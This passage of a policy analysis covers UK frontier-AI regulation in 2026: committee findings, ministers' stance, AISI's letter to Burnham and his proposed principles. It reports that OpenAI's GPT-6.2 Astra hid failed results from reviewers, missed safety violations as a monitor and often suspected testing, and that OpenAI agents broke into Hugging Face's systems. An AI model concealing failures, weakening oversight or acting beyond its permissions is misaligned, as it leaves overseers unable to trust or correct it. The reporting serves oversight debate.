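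The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached similar conclusions two months earlier, though it was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Because two committees with different concerns both found the law inadequate, it is harder to attribute the demand for legislation to fear of superintelligence. A single regulator would give businesses one body to deal with, whereas Byrne's five approaches could spread responsibility across several bodies unless the government's strategy prevents it.

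City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* covered a campaign by ControlAI for tougher rules when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. The group urged him to resist American pressure against strict regulation, and Lord Goldsmith complained that governments were far behind the companies. ControlAI would find much to support in the committee's list of ten gaps, but the list does not include the lack of a ban on building superintelligence. The proposals would regulate the race to build it, but developers that met every requirement could continue.

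### How much of the report comes from Kokotajlo

The MPs adopted part of Kokotajlo's argument. They wrote that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks", which resembles his claim that companies are building models they do not know how to control. They cite the answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 for that statement. The committee counted 13 October as the first session of its inquiry and began with the former insiders, so these answers almost certainly came from Kokotajlo's panel, though the question numbers do not show which of the four witnesses gave them.

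The first gap on the committee's list is that the UK has no standard of acceptable risk, which would have made it awkward for the MPs to endorse the phrase "catastrophically high". Their summary uses neither that phrase nor the estimate of a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity.

Much of their case does not depend on Kokotajlo's testimony. They cite the director general of MI5 on the interest of "rogue actors" in using AI for biological weapons, and they point to incidents that the companies and AISI have documented. Their concerns about open-weight models, compensation and public trust would apply even if superintelligence never arrived. Kokotajlo's warnings are most relevant to the proposed controls over training and internal use, because he expects the greatest danger to arise before a model reaches the public. Britain would also find those controls the hardest to enforce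 against a company in California.

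## The government's position before and after the hearing

The BIST Committee can recommend new powers, but it depends on ministers to introduce a bill, and for most of 2026 they showed little interest in doing so. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, the government still relied on those companies' consent.

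### What AISI can do

Ministers set up AISI as a research organisation inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament, so they can rename, redirect or close it without a vote. It has no power to demand a model, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justified the new body in its foreword by citing the "rapid and unexpected progress" that had produced ChatGPT. AISI was meant to keep ministers informed, which it could do without a regulator's powers as long as companies gave it access.

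In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript on the website Westminster Brief. When Anthropic reportedly withheld a later model that September, ministers had no legal means to obtain it.

Ministers usually defended the government's position by saying that Britain regulates AI where people use it. In a parliamentary exchange in May, also published by Westminster Brief, an MP argued that voluntary commitments through AISI were not enough for a technology that some scientists compare to nuclear weapons. The minister pointed to existing rules "at the point of use" and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Neither the rules nor the powers cover how a company trains a model or what its agents do during tests.

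### Ministers' evidence and letters

Narayan and two other ministers, Kate Dearden and Blair McDougall, gave evidence to Byrne's committee on 8 July. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that the session opened with a long discussion of growth. Narayan said the government would not spend heavily on a British frontier language model. It would back a few specialised fields, such as drug discovery, and put most of its effort into getting businesses to use AI. He had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to the UK, and he credited the government's AI growth zones, where data centres get faster permits, with attracting more than £28 billion of private investment.

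Byrne asked about Britain's dependence on the United States, which he said had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan wanted to secure enough chips, find more suppliers and build up British strengths that other countries would need. This policy gives ministers a reason to avoid quarrels with the US government and the companies that supply the technology.

Burnham became prime minister that month. Manthorpe had reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his advisers did not see AI "as a priority in itself". By September he was telling the United Nations that Britain could act as an "honest broker" in drawing up one set of global standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Wingate (2026) reported on 22 September in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI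 rules* that the UK had not signed a declaration led by Finland calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release.

The next day Narayan answered Byrne's letter about regulation. He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, which Byrne had evidently asked about (Narayan, 2026). Instead, he had published an article in The Times, and he enclosed a copy as a statement of the government's approach. The letter makes no proposal and sets no date. Narayan wrote that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules should respond, and were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

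Narayan was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK.

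John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but the state does not forbid the training. Copyright law also gives Britain no control over training in California, where a company could build superintelligence and then run it anywhere. The argument about infrastructure is weaker still, because it relies on a shortage that Narayan was trying to end. He had told MPs in July that building more data centres was essential to British sovereignty.

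### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government had one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update security rules for services the country depends on. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the bill's main effects: tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, new duties for data centres and managed IT providers, a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, and higher fines. The bill, as introduced in November 2025, set the maximum fine at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

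These rules would apply to AI developers only through their other activities. A developer that ran a large data centre in Britain, for example, would have to secure it and report serious attacks on it. The bill protects computer systems from any attacker, but it does not set out how a company should train a model, what tests the model must pass, or whether staff may use it to build the next one.

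If Hugging Face had been a British company within the bill's scope, it would have had to report the July break-in. The bill would not have required OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, to report what they had done to another company's systems.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) noted that the bill would let ministers add requirements later, but Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

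The bill had not become law by the start of December. On 30 November the government promised to pass it and to table an amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The week before, hackers had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline, apparently with help from AI. As the bill stood, the rules would not have covered the DWP.

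### The officials' panel

On 7 September, Byrne's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that its July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. De Zoete appeared in public on 13 October, on the last panel of the afternoon, with Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government had spread responsibility for AI across their three organisations. AISI tests the models, the Cabinet Office houses the AI minister, and the business department promotes the industry.

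Byrne said the next day that senior officials had admitted "that the Government has still not decided how or when it will act". He did not name the officials or quote their answers. The transcript should show whether an official volunteered this or merely declined to contradict him, which would be a much weaker admission.

The substance of Byrne's account is credible in either case, because Narayan had written three weeks earlier that every option remained open, and seven weeks after the hearing Burnham still had no timetable for a bill. However, the word "admission" may overstate the candour involved. Civil servants speak to select committees on behalf of ministers and cannot announce a policy that ministers have not settled, so an official who said that there was no decision yet was describing the state of government policy, not criticising it.

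### AISI's letter of 29 November

The following month, de Zoete expressed a much starker view in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written with AISI's research director, Nate Burnikell. They warned that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, prefacing this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". Burnham published the letter the next day.

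*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Meanwhile, companies are handing more of their research to AI, so development could speed up and be done increasingly by AI systems while people become less able to monitor them.

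De Zoete and Burnikell cited company figures on how far this has gone. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures show that the companies rely heavily on AI, but neither measures how much this speeds up their progress. Anthropic's figure depends on what it counts as leading a piece of work, and OpenAI's reflects the value of the computing its agents use, some of which may achieve little.

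AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, are more directly relevant to control. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI used it to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the actions. It may have done worse because the reasoning contained plausible excuses, though Faisal's account gives no cause. This is a serious problem for companies that use AI to monitor AI, because seeing the reasoning is supposed to make monitoring easier. The model also suspected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes any good behaviour in those runs less reassuring.

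The government's own testers agree with much of what Kokotajlo told MPs about control. Their agreement carries weight because AISI needs the companies' goodwill to keep testing models before release, which gives it a reason to be tactful. AISI also has an interest in ministers taking the danger seriously, since its budget depends on them. But de Zoete and Burnikell were more guarded than Kokotajlo. Their main judgement is about what could happen, and they gave no probability for it.

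A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), left out some of that caution. It attributed to AISI the view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by Byrne, those words are Burnham's own comment, made just after he read aloud a passage that called it "highly uncertain" how far the use of AI to build AI would go.

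### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November, Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other select committees. Byrne, one of those chairs, asked the questions on AI. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that Burnham told the MPs the world was at a "tipping point". Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may reflect victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI, but the subject was no longer hypothetical for ministers after the attack on the DWP.

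He proposed four principles as the start of an international discussion:

- **Control at every level.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
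- **AI for good.** Developers concentrate on beneficial uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The principles match some of the ten gaps in UK law much better than others.

| Gap in UK law | Nearest principle | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Independent verification | Close |
| Incident reporting | Transparency | Close |
| Access to models | Independent verification | Partial: no legal right of access |
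| Internal use and containment | Control at every level | Partial: no specific rules |
| Power to halt | Control at every level | Partial: unclear who would intervene |
| Open weights | AI for good | Partial: aims to keep models from bad actors |
| Risk thresholds | None | None |
| Evidence before release | None | None |
| Liability | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | None |

Two of the omissions would weaken the principles Burnham proposed. Independent experts would have no standard for judging a developer without a risk threshold, and transparency would depend on developers reporting their own failures if whistleblowers were not protected.

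It is also unclear who "we" refers to in Burnham's first principle, that "we need to be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene". If it means developers, the companies already accept the principle and would say they are working on it. If it means governments, ministers would need the legal power to stop a model, which they do not have.

### The G20 plan

Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, when he hosts their summit in Manchester. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments and to companies that want independent evaluations. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

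Burnham promised in September, before the hearing, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The November evidence added the principles, the Cabinet committee and greater urgency.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could block one. Its leaders also normally issue political declarations rather than treaties. Byrne's committee is seeking views on a convention, which, unlike a declaration, could create legal duties. Trump told the United Nations in September, hours before Burnham's speech, that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Burnham chose his language with this in mind, describing his aim as "global guardrails" and crediting the word to Trump.

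### What existed by early December

Britain had no AI bill by early December, and ministers had set no date for one. When the Liaison Committee asked about legislation, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported.

Ministers also owe the BIST Committee a formal reply to its report. The reply is due by 18 January 2027 under the usual two-month convention, and none was known to have been published by 5 December. On 20 November, the government responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called in September for a broad AI law. Ministers stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators in that response. Burnham's warning came ten days later, and the reply to Byrne will show whether the change of tone has altered the government's view of domestic law.

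In the autumn Budget, the government committed another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers also planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. These measures would help Britain withstand attacks but would not change what AI developers are allowed to do.

On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced a separate framework that grew out of a meeting the King convened in September. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the framework's ten principles. Despite LaCasse's headline, the framework is a foundation's initiative, not a government measure.

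### Faster action or more investment

People who want quicker legislation object mainly to the timetable. Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters think an AI that outperforms the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the G20 leaders could meet in Manchester after the development they want to control has already happened. Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before the summit but did not say what would make him do so.

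Ritchie argues that the case for binding rules no longer rests on predictions. The 2024 manifesto promise concerned what AI might one day do. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major incident. A regulator that supervises how a bank uses AI cannot do much about a model that helps strangers hack the bank, so Ritchie wants rules for the model itself.

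The opposing worry is that Britain would lose investment and access. Byrne told ministers in July that American companies were among the main beneficiaries of the growth zones, and a company that disliked a British law could build its next data centre elsewhere. Ministers have £28 billion of private money to protect. But data centres go where there is land, electricity and planning permission, and a developer that sells its models in Britain would have to follow British rules wherever it kept its computers.

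Access to American models is the harder problem. The White House opposes measures that could make American firms lose ground to Asian rivals, and a British law that offended it might lead to more restrictions on foreigners' use of those models. Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off foreigners' access to Fable in the summer. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so holding back from regulation had not protected its access.

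An international agreement would give companies less reason to leave Britain and the US government less reason to retaliate, but waiting for one lets the countries with the most to lose from regulation decide when Britain can start regulating. Some of the committee's proposals don't need other countries' consent. Parliament could protect whistleblowers in the companies' London offices and give AISI a basis in law without waiting for Manchester, and neither step would give a developer much reason to invest elsewhere.
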